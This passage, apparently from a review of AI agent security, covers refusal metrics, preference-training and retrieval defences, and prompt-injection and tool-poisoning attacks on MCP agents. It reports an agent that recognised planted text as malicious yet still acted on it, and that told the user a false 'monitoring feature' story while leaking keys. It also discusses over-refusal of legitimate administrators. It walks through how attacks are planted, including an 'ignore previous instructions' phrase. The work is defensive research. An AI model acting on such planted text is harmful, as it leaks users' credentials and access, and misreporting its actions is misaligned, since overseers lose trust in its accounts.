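Because a model's responses to the same request vary, Halloran generated ten responses to each request and defined three refusal rates. Let n be the number of harmful requests, m the number of responses to each, and rᵢ the number of refusals among the responses to request i. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

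Strict refusal rate = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[rᵢ = m]

Majority refusal rate = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[rᵢ > m/2]

Mean refusal rate = (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ/m

A request counts towards the strict rate only if the model refuses it all ten times. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of refusing any request on each independent try. Its mean rate is about 90% and its majority rate is close to 100%, but its strict rate is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An attacker who could try each request ten times would succeed at least once with about 65% of them.

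In practice, refusals are not spread so evenly. With one of the defences described below, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B had a mean rate of 64.3% and a strict rate of 19.3%. If every request had the same 64.3% chance of refusal, the strict rate would be about 1%. The model must therefore have refused some requests almost every time and others much less often, so the mean alone is not enough to calculate the strict rate.

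Halloran recommends the strict rate because one successful attack can give an attacker access to a computer. This is the right measure when the attacker can keep trying, but the mean rate is a better guide when the attacker has only one chance, such as when an agent will read the attacker's document only once.

### Direct preference optimization

Developers often train models on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which people prefer. The older method first trains a separate reward model to predict people's preferences, then uses reinforcement learning to make the language model produce responses with high rewards. A penalty keeps the language model close to its original behaviour. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed how to reach the same goal without a separate reward model.

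Their method, DPO, rests on a known solution to the reinforcement-learning problem. For a given reward r(x, y), the best model is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is a response, and π(y|x) is the probability that a model gives that response. π_ref is the original model, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1, and computing it would mean summing over every possible response. Solving the equation for the reward gives

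r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The standard Bradley–Terry model of preferences assumes that the probability of people preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Z(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels out of that difference. This leaves a loss, the quantity that training minimises, which depends only on the language model's own probabilities:

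L_DPO = −E[log σ(β log[π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)])]

π_θ is the model in training, y_w is the preferred response and y_l is the other one. The logistic function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and E is the average over the training pairs. For a harmful request in MCP-FBAs, y_w is a refusal and y_l is the series of tool calls that carries out the attack. For a legitimate request, y_w is the correct tool call and y_l swaps in a tool with the opposite function, such as writing a file instead of reading it.

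At the start of training, π_θ and π_ref are identical, so both logarithms are 0, σ(0) is 0.5, and the loss is about 0.69. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of a refusal and halves that of the attack, the difference between the logarithms becomes log 4, σ gives 0.8, and the loss falls to about 0.22. The size of each further adjustment depends on how wrongly the model still ranks the pair, so pairs that the model has already learned produce smaller adjustments.

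The loss measures change from the original model, so a low loss does not guarantee a refusal. If the refusal's probability rises from 0.1% to 0.2% and the attack's falls from 80% to 40%, the loss falls by the same amount as in the example above, but the model is still 200 times as likely to carry out the attack as to give that refusal. This may be one reason why DPO has only a limited effect on falsely benign requests, though the experiments did not test it.

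### SafeDPO

People sometimes prefer a harmful response because it is more helpful, and ordinary DPO then trains the model towards it. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by using labels that mark each response as safe or unsafe. It leaves a pair unchanged if the preferred response is safe, swaps the two if only the other response is safe, and discards the pair if both are unsafe. It also adds a safety margin, which trains the model more strongly towards the safe response when the other is unsafe.

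Kim and colleagues tested SafeDPO on XSTest, a benchmark with 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, some of which sound dangerous. The SafeDPO model gave no harmful answers to the unsafe prompts, while 18.5% of the answers from a model trained with DPO to prefer harmless responses were harmful. However, the SafeDPO model fully or partly refused 12.4% of the safe prompts, compared with 4% for the DPO model.

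In MCP-FBAs, the preferred response to a harmful request is always a refusal, and both responses to a legitimate request are harmless, though one uses the wrong tool. SafeDPO therefore never swaps the preferred and rejected responses. It differs from DPO here only in the extra margin on harmful requests, so a large improvement over DPO would be surprising.

### RAG-Pref

Both of these methods change the model itself. Halloran (2026), in *Training-Free Refusal of MCP Exploits via Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, instead gives the model examples to consult when a request arrives. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection for text related to a request and adds it to the model's context. Halloran's version, RAG-Pref, retrieves bad examples as well as good ones:

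1. Before any request arrives, software converts the preferred and dispreferred responses from the training data into vectors, lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings. It stores the two kinds separately.
2. When a request arrives, the software converts it into a vector in the same way.
3. It finds the k preferred responses and the k dispreferred responses whose vectors are closest to the request.
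4. It adds both sets to the system prompt, with an instruction to follow the preferred examples and avoid the others.
5. The model generates its response as usual.

For a model with 14 billion parameters, preparing the examples for RAG-Pref took about six seconds, compared with 13.3 hours for DPO training. Generating the test responses took 1.8 hours with RAG-Pref and 1.4 hours with the DPO model. RAG-Pref needs no access to the model's internals, so a developer could also use it with a model available only as an online service.

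Halloran supports the use of bad examples with a result from information theory. Let X be the request, Y the response, and Zʷ and Zˡ the retrieved good and bad examples. The mutual information I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and it splits into two parts:

I(Y; Zʷ, Zˡ | X) = I(Y; Zʷ | X) + I(Y; Zˡ | X, Zʷ)

The last term is the bad examples' contribution, and it can never be negative. Under mild assumptions it is greater than zero, so the bad examples influence the response. The theorem does not establish that they make the response safer, so the case for RAG-Pref depends on the experiments. Ordinary RAG, which retrieves only good examples, also gives the model information, yet it lowered the refusal rates of Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

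### Results on the 115 test requests

Halloran compared the methods on five open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives mean refusal rates over ten responses to each of the 115 test requests.

| Model | No added defence | DPO | SafeDPO | RAG-Pref | RAG-Pref and DPO | RAG-Pref and SafeDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 32% | 45% | 47% | 63% | 74% | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% | 43% | 45% | 95% | 97% | 97% |
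| Llama-3.2-1B | 15% | 31% | 40% | 28% | 58% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 14% | 15% | 13% | 59% | 59% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 16% | 18% | 19% | 64% | 68% | 64% |

Without an added defence, no model refused more than 35% of the time, although most had already received safety training from their developers. DPO and SafeDPO raised the highest rate only to 47%. The two methods differed by two percentage points or less in four of the five models, or about two requests out of 115. Training had almost no effect on the two DeepSeek models, which learned step-by-step reasoning from a larger model's output. Training the larger one on six times as many passes through the data did not help, and none of nine alternative versions of the DPO loss did better than the standard one on Llama-3.2-1B.

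RAG-Pref raised the refusal rate for Llama-3.1-8B from 35% to 95%. On the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, it reached only 28%. SafeDPO alone did better on that model, and a rival method that adjusts the model's token probabilities as it writes reached 59%. RAG-Pref and SafeDPO together reached 88%, far more than either alone. Halloran describes RAG-Pref as a reminder of what the model learned in training, since RAG-Pref and the training draw on the same examples.

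Even with the best defence tested, an attacker who repeats a request can sometimes succeed. In the 2025 experiments, Halloran reported a strict refusal rate for Llama-3.1-8B of 23.8% without a defence, 34% with DPO, 73.4% with RAG-Pref and 79.8% with both. With both, the mean refusal rate was 97%, but about one request in five still succeeded at least once in ten attempts. The 2025 averages across models are less reliable. Halloran gives an average strict rate of 6.7% for eight models after DPO, but two of them had rates of 34% and 23.9%, so the average would be 7.2% even if the other six had strict rates of zero.

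The 47% figure is not a general limit on what training can achieve, either. *Before Retrieval Begins* trained seven open models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers. None of the examples contained a tool call. On 296 new harmful tasks, the share that led to a harmful call fell most in Mistral-Nemo-12B, by 61.5 percentage points. It fell by 54.8 points in Hermes-3 and by 19.6 in Llama-3.1-8B, and these three models still made at least 94.9% of their legitimate calls. The other four runs had serious side effects. Llama-3.2-3B's rate of legitimate calls fell to 80.7%, Qwen2.5-7B repeated fragments of tool calls, and Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped calling tools for legitimate requests. Each model had only one training run, so some of the difference between them may be chance.

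Another way to get more refusals is to give the model a tool for refusing. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5 never refused AgentHarm's harmful tasks when they worked as plain tool-calling agents. After the researchers added a safety-reasoning step and a refusal tool, without further training, both models refused more than 90% of the harmful tasks. On a separate benchmark, GPT-4o still completed 93% of the harmless tasks and GPT-5 99%.

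### Gaps in the evidence

A high refusal rate is useful only if the agent still carries out legitimate work, and the 2026 comparison did not measure whether models still carried out legitimate file requests. Halloran instead used two tests of general conversation. RAG-Pref improved the scores on these tests, but a model can do well on both and still refuse to open an ordinary log file.

The 2025 experiments included 171 legitimate file requests, and the models accepted nearly all of them under every defence. However, Halloran had chosen the automatic judge partly because it counted every response to those same requests as an acceptance. The judge also rechecked apparent refusals of legitimate requests and apparent acceptances of harmful ones, but not the opposite cases, so rechecking could only make a defence look better. The near-perfect acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence that the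 defences don't interfere with legitimate requests.

Another problem is that the judge classified what the models wrote. If a model can write a refusal and make the harmful call in the same turn, the judge may miss the call. A test of an agent's safety has to check the calls, and preferably the state of the files afterwards.

Halloran leaves adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defence, to future work. They matter especially for RAG-Pref because it depends on finding stored attacks that resemble the new request. The 115 test requests came from the same catalogue as the stored examples, and the same model wrote them in the same style, which favoured retrieval. An attacker who knew the collection could try to word a request so that it resembles the legitimate examples more than the attacks.

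The models in the table are also small and old by the standards of late 2026, and Halloran did not test any frontier models on the dataset. The results show how much each defence changed these five models, but they can't be used to estimate how often a current commercial agent would refuse the same requests.

### The administrator and the intruder

The same request can be proper from one person and harmful from another, and better training cannot change that. System administrators add SSH keys to computers so that colleagues can log in. Developers search their own files for lost API keys, and the credential-theft request that Llama carried out was an ordinary file search of this kind. An intruder's request can use the same words and lead to the same tool calls. Whether the request is harmful depends on who is asking, whose key it is and whether the computer's owner has agreed.

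A model can respond only to what is in its context, so it is equally likely to refuse an administrator and an intruder who type the same words in the same context. Suppose 1,000 people ask an agent to add a key and one of them is an intruder. A model that refuses such requests 95% of the time will probably stop the intruder, but it will also turn away about 949 of the 999 people with a legitimate reason. Training can help where the wording or surrounding conversation differs between the two groups, but otherwise a higher refusal rate means more false refusals.

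Stating a role in the request does not solve the problem, since an intruder can claim to be an administrator. Claude would have refused the self-described developer just as firmly if the story had been true. More useful evidence has to come from a source the requester does not control, such as a login system that identifies the requester to the host or a list of company-approved keys.

*AgentBoundary* (2026) tests whether a model uses such evidence by comparing versions of the same workflow that differ only in a safety-critical condition. It counts unnecessary refusals as well as harmful actions. A model that refuses both versions, or carries out both, has not responded to that condition. MCP-FBAs cannot provide this comparison because its harmful and legitimate requests differ in wording and task.

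When the context does not show whether a request is harmful, the agent can ask the user. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes a training method in which agents carry out harmless requests, refuse malicious ones and ask the user to confirm sensitive actions. Asking helps if the instruction came from a document, because the computer's owner sees the question and can say no, but it does not help if an intruder is at the owner's keyboard and answers instead.

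## Instructions hidden in documents and web pages

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts text where the agent will read it, without needing access to the user's assistant. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) credits the definition of this attack to 2023 work by Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues. A year earlier, Perez and Ribeiro had shown that a user could make a model disregard its developer's instructions, whereas in the attacks Greshake and colleagues described, the user is the victim.

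The planted instruction may ask for something harmless in itself. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent who else is coming to an event. Text planted in the calendar entry makes the agent email a greeting to an address the attacker chose. Refusal training does not help here because sending a greeting isn't harmful. The model has to recognise instead that the calendar entry has no authority to instruct it.

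### From a stored file to a Slack message

Radosevich and Halloran's 2025 audit includes an early attack of this kind on MCP servers, which they call Retrieval-Agent Deception (RADE). The attacker writes a file about some theme, puts it where people will download it and waits for someone to ask an agent about that theme. In the demonstration, the theme was MCP. The file held one sentence, which praised the Filesystem server and presented sending certain credentials to a named person over Slack as one of the server's features. The credentials were for OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

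The user ran Claude 3.7 in Claude Desktop with all four of the audit's servers connected. The attack went as follows:

1. The user asked Claude to build a Chroma database from local files, including the planted one.
2. The user asked Claude to query the database for information about MCP and to perform any returned actions.
3. Claude called `query_documents`, which returned the planted sentence.
4. Claude called `printEnv` and found an OpenAI key and a Hugging Face token, both of which the user's configuration had passed to the Everything server.
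5. Claude called `slack_list_channels`, chose a channel about AI security and tried to post the keys there with `slack_post_message`. This failed because it had not joined the channel.
6. Claude looked up the named person with `slack_get_users` and sent both keys in a direct message.

Radosevich and Halloran describe the result as a company-wide notification, but their transcript ends with the direct message. Either way, the keys went to the user's own Slack workspace, so an attacker would need access to messages there. Their second demonstration did not require Slack access. The planted file described creating a list of accepted SSH keys, and Claude used the Filesystem server to create that list with the attacker's key in it.

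The sentence in the first file described what a piece of software supposedly did, but gave no order. Claude wrote that this suggested "a security monitoring feature" for detecting and reporting sensitive variables, then did the supposed feature's work itself. In its closing summary, Claude told the user that the function "has been manually performed". The Slack message also took the form of an automatic alert, so whoever read it got the same false explanation.

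Claude had reason to doubt this explanation, because its context listed the Filesystem server's tools and none of them can send a message. But once Claude had accepted it, the later calls made sense, since a monitoring feature would read the variables and report what it found. The explanation also made the disclosure seem protective, which may be why Claude raised no objection.

### Permission in advance

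The user had told Claude in advance to perform any actions the database returned, when neither of them knew what those would be. This makes the result much weaker evidence of how models treat planted text in general. Claude interpreted a very broad request in a way the user would not have wanted, rather than setting it aside in favour of a stranger's. Radosevich and Halloran did not repeat the query without that instruction, so their demonstration cannot show whether Claude would have posted the keys after an ordinary search. They also report no success rate.

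However, the permission does not excuse the outcome. Someone who approves "any returned actions" presumably expects them to relate to the task, and a human assistant would check before sending passwords to a third party. People also give agents similar permission in ordinary work, such as when they ask an agent to follow a project's setup guide or deal with the messages in an inbox. RADE therefore shows that a model can fail to put sensible limits on a broad instruction, which is narrower than showing that it obeys whatever it reads.

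### A recipe page in place of a file

RADE works only if the user downloads the attacker's file, which gives a cautious user a chance to avoid it. Later in 2025, Halloran removed this step in an attack called Total Retrieval-Agent Deception (TRADE). The planted text was at the bottom of a web page with a vegan chili recipe. The user asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to add the page to a database, and Claude read it with the Puppeteer server and stored it with Chroma. The user then asked for information about MCP and again gave Claude permission to perform any returned actions.

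In the first of two demonstrations, Claude stored the whole page without flagging anything unusual. When the query returned the planted text, Claude replaced the user's list of accepted SSH keys with one that contained the attacker's key. The attacker could then log in, and any keys on the old list no longer worked.

In the second demonstration, Claude recognised the attack but still carried it out. It judged the planted text suspicious and left it out of the database, so the query returned nothing about MCP. Claude then went back to the web page to look for the text, found it and noted that the command could give someone remote access. It carried out the command anyway, on the ground that the user had given permission, although the permission covered actions returned by the query and there were none. Claude also referred to the suspicious content "you mentioned", although Claude had mentioned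 it first.

TRADE takes less work for the attacker, since posting a page is easier than getting someone to download a file. The user still has to store the page, ask about the right topic and approve the resulting actions. Few people who save a chili recipe will later ask about MCP, so a real attacker would choose a topic closer to the page's subject. Halloran suggests trending topics and points to companies whose agents collect web pages automatically. Like RADE, TRADE was demonstrated on an old model, with no success rate reported.

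### Text that fits the task

An agent reads tool results partly to find out what to do next, so planted text is more likely to work if it looks like a step of the task. In one of Rashidi's test cases, the user asked for a summary of a financial report, and text planted in the report was worded as a compliance rule that required sending the data to a regulator. GPT-4o-mini sent the data to the attacker's address.

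Rashidi also compared four ways of wording the same demand, each in 20 trials with GPT-4o-mini. The attack succeeded in 25% of trials with a plain instruction, 55% when the text claimed that the user would benefit, 60% when it claimed authority and 75% when it assigned the agent a new role. Giving the agent a reason to act may therefore help the attacker, but the success rate for the authority claim did not differ from any of the others by a statistically significant amount.

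A planted text can work without resembling the user's task. Hofer and colleagues used an automated search in which one model wrote planted texts, another scored the agent's responses, and the first improved on the best attempts. Some texts targeted a single known task, while others had to work across many tasks the attacker could not foresee. The general texts succeeded at least as often as the specific ones, so an attacker does not need to know what the user will ask.

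The way the host presents a page also affects compliance. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages containing planted instructions from real sites. Compliance reached 8% for smaller models when they received the page as plain text. It was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure, which preserves clues such as whether a sentence comes from a hidden comment. These rates are far below Rashidi's, but the models, tasks and planted texts all differed, so the gap cannot be attributed to any one of them.

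### Position in the run

In May 2026, Rashidi tested whether the point at which an agent encounters planted text affects whether an attack succeeds. Each of the 20 tasks, such as looking up meetings or finding a file, had a planned sequence of three tools. Rashidi added the planted text to the result of the first, second, third, fourth or fifth tool and counted an attack as successful if the attacker's target, such as an email address, appeared in the arguments of a call that could cause harm. GPT-4o-mini did each task once for each position.

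Success fell from 60% when the planted text was in the first result to 20% in the second, 10% in the third and 0% in the fourth and fifth. Most of the decline occurred because the agent often finished before it reached the planted text, rather than because it grew more resistant.

| Position of the planted text | Followed | Reached but not followed | Never reached | Followed, among runs that reached it |
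|---|---|---|---|---|
| First result | 12 | 6 | 2 | 12 of 18 |
| Second result | 4 | 3 | 13 | 4 of 7 |
| Third result | 2 | 5 | 13 | 2 of 7 |
| Fourth result | 0 | 4 | 16 | 0 of 4 |
| Fifth result | 0 | 1 | 19 | 0 of 1 |

No task needed a fourth tool, so the agent could reach the last two positions only by making extra calls. Among the runs that reached the text, the success rate was 67% at the first result and 57% at the second, a much smaller drop than in the headline figures. The later rows contain too few such runs to establish how much position affected the model's resistance, and one of the two successes at the third position came from a run in which the agent called the third tool first.

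Rashidi points out that 12 of the 18 successes came from the first result and suggests that cleaning only that result would have prevented two-thirds of them. That proportion depends on the test's short tasks and equal numbers of trials at each position. A programming agent may read dozens of files before it finishes, and an attacker who knew that the host cleaned only the first result would plant the text in a later one.

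Claude Haiku 4.5 did not follow the planted text at any position. With the text in the first result, the model called no tools in 9 of the 20 runs, so it could not have read the text. In the other 11, it called at least one tool and did not do what the attacker wanted. The absence of successful attacks therefore reflects both real resistance and a tendency to answer without looking anything up, and that tendency also makes an agent less useful.

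### Training models to rank instructions

Developers try to teach models that some parts of the context have more authority than others. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this idea in 2024 as the instruction hierarchy. They ranked the system message first, the user's message second and tool results last. OpenAI later added a level for the application's developer between the system and the user.

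Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give the ranking a precise form. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses and Cᵢ the set of responses that satisfy the instructions at level i, starting from the top. Then, for each level in turn,

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they do not.

The model follows an instruction unless doing so would violate a higher-priority one. Suppose the system message requires answers in English, the user asks for a summary of a report, and the report tells the model to answer in French. Answering in French would violate the system message, so the model ignores the report's instruction.

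If the report also tells the model to email a copy to an outside address, a response that summarises the report in English and sends the email satisfies the instructions at every level, so the rule as written allows it. Many planted instructions likewise add to the user's request without contradicting it. But Guo and colleagues describe tool messages as untrusted and test whether models resist such additions, so they are aiming for stricter behaviour than their formula requires.

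*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) closes this gap with a five-level ranking in which retrieved data and tool results have no authority to give instructions. A strict version of this rule creates a different problem, because agents legitimately act on what they read, such as when they correct a call after an error message or follow a setup guide at the user's request. Neither ranking settles the RADE case, because the document had no authority of its own but the user had told Claude to act on whatever it retrieved.

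For training, Guo and colleagues built simple tasks that a short program could grade, such as never revealing a PIN or always including a certain word. Each task had a high-priority instruction and an empty slot for a conflicting, lower-priority message. An attacking model filled the slot by proposing a message, testing it on the model being trained and revising it. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model being trained for obeying the higher-priority instruction. Some tasks contained harmless requests that only looked forbidden, so refusing everything would not earn a high score.

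The researchers trained GPT-5-Mini in this way. On OpenAI's internal test of planted instructions, which include attempts to make an agent send malicious emails, the model resisted 100% of attacks after training, up from 44%. On a public test, CyberSecEval 2, it improved only from 88% to 91%. The trained model did slightly worse in some other areas. For example, judges preferred its answers to those of the older model o1 in 66% of comparisons, down from 71% before training.

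### What the ranking does not prevent

A perfect score on a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that a model can withstand an attacker who keeps trying. Guo and colleagues paid 127 people to attack the models, let them refine their attempts, and offered bonuses for success. The testers broke 36.2% of the tasks with the original model and 11.7% with the trained model, even though they made more attempts per task against the trained model. In a separate test, the researchers trained another model to attack the trained model, and the attacker's success rate started low but rose during its training.

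Both of these adaptive tests used the simple text tasks, where a successful attack might, for example, extract a PIN. The planted-instruction tests involved tools but used fixed attacks, so Guo and colleagues did not measure how well the trained model resists planted text from an attacker who adapts to it. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) identifies a similar gap in an earlier test, IHEval, which covers tool results but supplies the tool calls and results in advance instead of letting the model make its own calls.

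Hofer and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on working agents. They used 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, and checked the state of the simulated email, banking, travel and messaging systems afterwards. Their attacks succeeded in 45.2% of trials against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and in about 5% against GPT-5, for which OpenAI publishes an explicit order of authority. They also found that attack texts developed on small open models did not work on GPT-5, so an attacker would need to test attempts on GPT-5 itself, where the provider may notice them.

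Training models to favor higher-priority instructions has clearly reduced the problem, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that a model can still give a lower-priority request more internal weight than a system instruction.

### Planted instructions on the public web

Khodayari and colleagues also measured how common planted instructions are. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 for 3,963 phrases, such as commands to ignore previous instructions. They confirmed 12,075 instances on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. Adding results from two search engines for internet-connected devices brought the total to roughly 15,300. The method would miss text like RADE's, which contains no such phrase, so the true number is probably higher.

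Site operators had placed 80.6% of the 12,075 instructions themselves, often in technical headers that human visitors never see. Most of the instructions were not attempts to take over a visitor's agent. The most common template was a request for random numbers. Others were meant to keep AI systems from using a site's content, expose automated visitors or improve a company's reputation. Khodayari and colleagues conclude that the instructions currently cause disruption more than they control agents.

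Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) cites this survey as evidence that planted instructions have moved from demonstrations to routine use. Planting text has become routine, but the survey doesn't show that attackers routinely succeed. The share of observed inputs that the company's own systems detected as long and malicious rose about fivefold from March to May 2026, to nearly 1%. Check Point Research infers that indirect prompt injection is growing, because long inputs are more typical of documents and web pages, but it did not count successful attacks either.

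The same report describes ordinary businesses planting hidden instructions. Microsoft found 50 examples, from 31 companies, in links labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking a link could make an assistant save a lasting note that the company was a trusted source. In a demonstration by Check Point's researchers, a user with no special privileges sent a series of Discord messages that gradually filled the memory of OpenClaw, an AI agent, with such notes. The agent then ran a malicious command that it had refused before. Saved notes thus let planted text affect tasks long after the agent first read it.

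### An issue title at Cline

The best-documented incident with real consequences happened at Cline, which makes an AI programming tool. According to Cline, in December 2025 the company set up an automatic workflow in which Claude sorted problem reports filed on GitHub. Any GitHub user could file a report, no person reviewed the titles before Claude read them, and Claude could run commands on the machine where it worked. Someone could therefore put instructions in a report's title and have Claude carry them out.

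The security researcher Adnan Khan discovered the weakness. Khan confirmed it on a copy of Cline's code repository, not the original, according to a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database. The timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* shows that another account had opened and closed a series of test reports on Cline's repository on 31 January 2026. Khan's last private warning, on 7 February, went unanswered. Khan published the findings two days later, and Cline fixed the workflow within about 30 minutes.

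On 17 February, someone used a stolen publishing token, a credential for releasing new versions, to release an altered version of Cline's command-line tool. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* reports that it was available for about eight hours and silently installed another program. According to a blog post quoted in LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), that program was OpenClaw, and the attacker got the token by planting instructions in the title of a GitHub issue. The post also reports about 4,000 downloads, which is not necessarily the number of computers affected.

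Cline also traces the incident to the workflow, but says that no user received malicious code and that nobody took user data. OpenClaw is a real product and not malware in itself, which may explain the first claim. Even so, people who installed an update received an agent with full access to their computers without agreeing to it. Fixing the workflow on 9 February did not prevent this, because the stolen token still worked eight days later.

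## Instructions hidden in tool descriptions

Tool poisoning hides instructions in a tool's description, which the model receives as soon as the host connects to the tool's server. The model may then follow those instructions during any later task, even one unrelated to the attacker's tool. The attack on Cline, by contrast, depended on an agent reading the title of a problem report.

### The first demonstrations

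Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025) introduced the term and described two experiments with the code editor Cursor. In one, a malicious server offered a tool that added two numbers but also took a text argument. According to its description, the tool would work only if the model first read the user's SSH private key and a configuration file that often holds credentials for other servers, then passed their contents in the text argument. When the user asked for a sum, the agent read the files and sent their contents to the attacker's server. Cursor asked the user to approve the call but did not show the full arguments.

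In the other experiment, Invariant Labs also connected Cursor to a trusted email server. They changed the adding tool's description to say that all emails had to go to a certain address for technical reasons. The agent then sent every email there, even when the user had named a different recipient. The agent did not need to call the adding tool for this to happen, and the change was visible only in the arguments of the email call.

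*Jumping the line*, published later that month by the security company Trail of Bits, calls the weakness "line jumping" because the attack takes effect before the user has any tool call to refuse. In the company's example, the tool description included a claim that the user's computer ran an unusual operating system on which every command needed a certain prefix. The prefix opened the user's home folder to every account on the computer. Claude Desktop and the other applications that Trail of Bits tested followed this instruction when they used other tools. The host may still ask the user to approve the altered command, but people often consult an assistant about commands they don't understand, so they are unlikely to notice the added prefix.

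### Three forms, often combined

A poisoned description can interfere with another server's tool, as in the email experiment. Security researchers call this shadowing, and it works because the descriptions from all servers share one context.

A description can also change after the user has approved it, which researchers call a rug pull. Some hosts show the description when the user installs a server but don't notify the user of later changes. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When MCP Servers Attack*, point out that a server's setup instructions may include a setting that makes the host install the server's latest version at every launch. An attacker can then change the description just by publishing an update.

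In the third form, the description leads the agent to change the arguments of a legitimate call. The agent still calls the tool the user expects, so a user who checks only the tool's name will find nothing wrong.

One attack can take all three forms. In Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), a malicious server offered a fact-of-the-day tool with a harmless description. On its second launch, the server switched to a description containing instructions to redirect messages sent through a trusted WhatsApp server to the attacker's number and attach the user's earlier messages. The agent followed these instructions without calling the fact tool.

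Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, tested shadowing in four hosts. It worked in most pairings of Cursor, Windsurf and Cline with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fourth host, Claude Desktop, sometimes blocked the call with a message that the request appeared to violate its usage policy, but at other times it displayed the message and made the call anyway.

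Studies disagree about whether shadowing is harder than poisoning a tool that the agent calls. *Beyond the Protocol* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested both on five models and found average success rates of 52% for shadowing and 64% for ordinary poisoning. In *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026), which used four models from the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, shadowing succeeded more often, at 34.5% against 22.6% for ordinary poisoning. Both studies included GPT-4o, but shadowing succeeded against it 0% of the time in one and 32.1% in the other. The wording of the descriptions and the choice of tasks must therefore matter a great deal.

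### The design of MCPTox

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, August 2025) was the first large test of tool poisoning, with 1,348 cases built on 45 real MCP servers and 353 of their tools. Each case combines an ordinary user request with a poisoned tool. GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 helped draft the cases from examples, and the researchers checked by hand that a legitimate tool on the same server could carry out the malicious action.

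For each case, the researchers put the poisoned tool into the model's system prompt alongside the server's real tools. They then gave the model the user's request and recorded which tools it tried to call and with what arguments. The cases follow three patterns:

| Pattern | How it works | Example | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function hijacking with an explicit trigger | The user asks for what the poisoned tool claims to do, and the model calls a different, privileged tool | The user asks for the time, and the model reads an SSH key | 36.7% |
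| Function hijacking with an implicit trigger | The poisoned tool poses as a background process with a rule about some other kind of task | The user asks for a new file, and the model first reads an SSH key as a "security check" | 26.7% |
| Parameter tampering with an implicit trigger | The model makes the call that the user wanted but changes an argument | The user asks to email a colleague, and the model enters the attacker's address | 46.7% |

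Wang and colleagues' counts for the patterns, 224, 548 and 725, add up to 1,497 instead of 1,348, so the share of each pattern in the final set is uncertain.

In all three patterns, a legitimate tool performs the malicious action, and the model never has to call the poisoned one. This makes the attack harder to notice. It also gets around restrictions that hosts place on new tools, since the legitimate tool already has the necessary permissions.

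Each valid response received one of four labels. "Success" means the model used a legitimate tool to perform the malicious action. "Ignored" means it followed the user's request as if the hidden instructions were absent. "Direct execution" means the model called the poisoned tool itself, which Wang and colleagues count as a failed attack because it is not stealthy. "Refused" means the model identified the instructions as malicious or suspicious and declined to follow them. The attack success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of valid responses.

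### What the models did

The tests covered 16 models, four of them with reasoning both on and off, for a total of 20 settings. The attacks succeeded in 36.5% of cases on average. The rate was highest for o1-mini, at 72.8%, followed by DeepSeek-R1 at 70.9% and Phi-4 at 70.2%. The lowest was 5.1%, for Qwen3-14B with reasoning off.

Very few attacks failed because a model recognised them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at below 3%. Models ignored most of the unsuccessful attacks, perhaps because they did not connect the hidden rule with the task. Another 18.9% ended in direct execution, which is also unsafe because a call to a malicious tool can itself send data to the attacker, as in Invariant Labs' first experiment. Wang and colleagues attribute the low refusal rate to the attack itself, which asks for an unauthorised use of a trusted tool and contains nothing that a filter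 for harmful content would catch.

The researchers also added emphasis to the hidden instructions. Marking them as important raised the average success rate by 2.0 percentage points, and telling the model to ignore all previous instructions raised it by 2.6. The effects seem to vary by model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, parameter tampering worked in 47.7% of cases with plain wording and 53.7% with the order to ignore earlier instructions, but only 6.4% when the text was marked as important.

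MCPTox records the tool calls a model attempts but does not run them. Its success rates therefore measure how often the model complied, and a host could still have blocked those calls before they caused harm.

### Why instructions for tool results failed in descriptions

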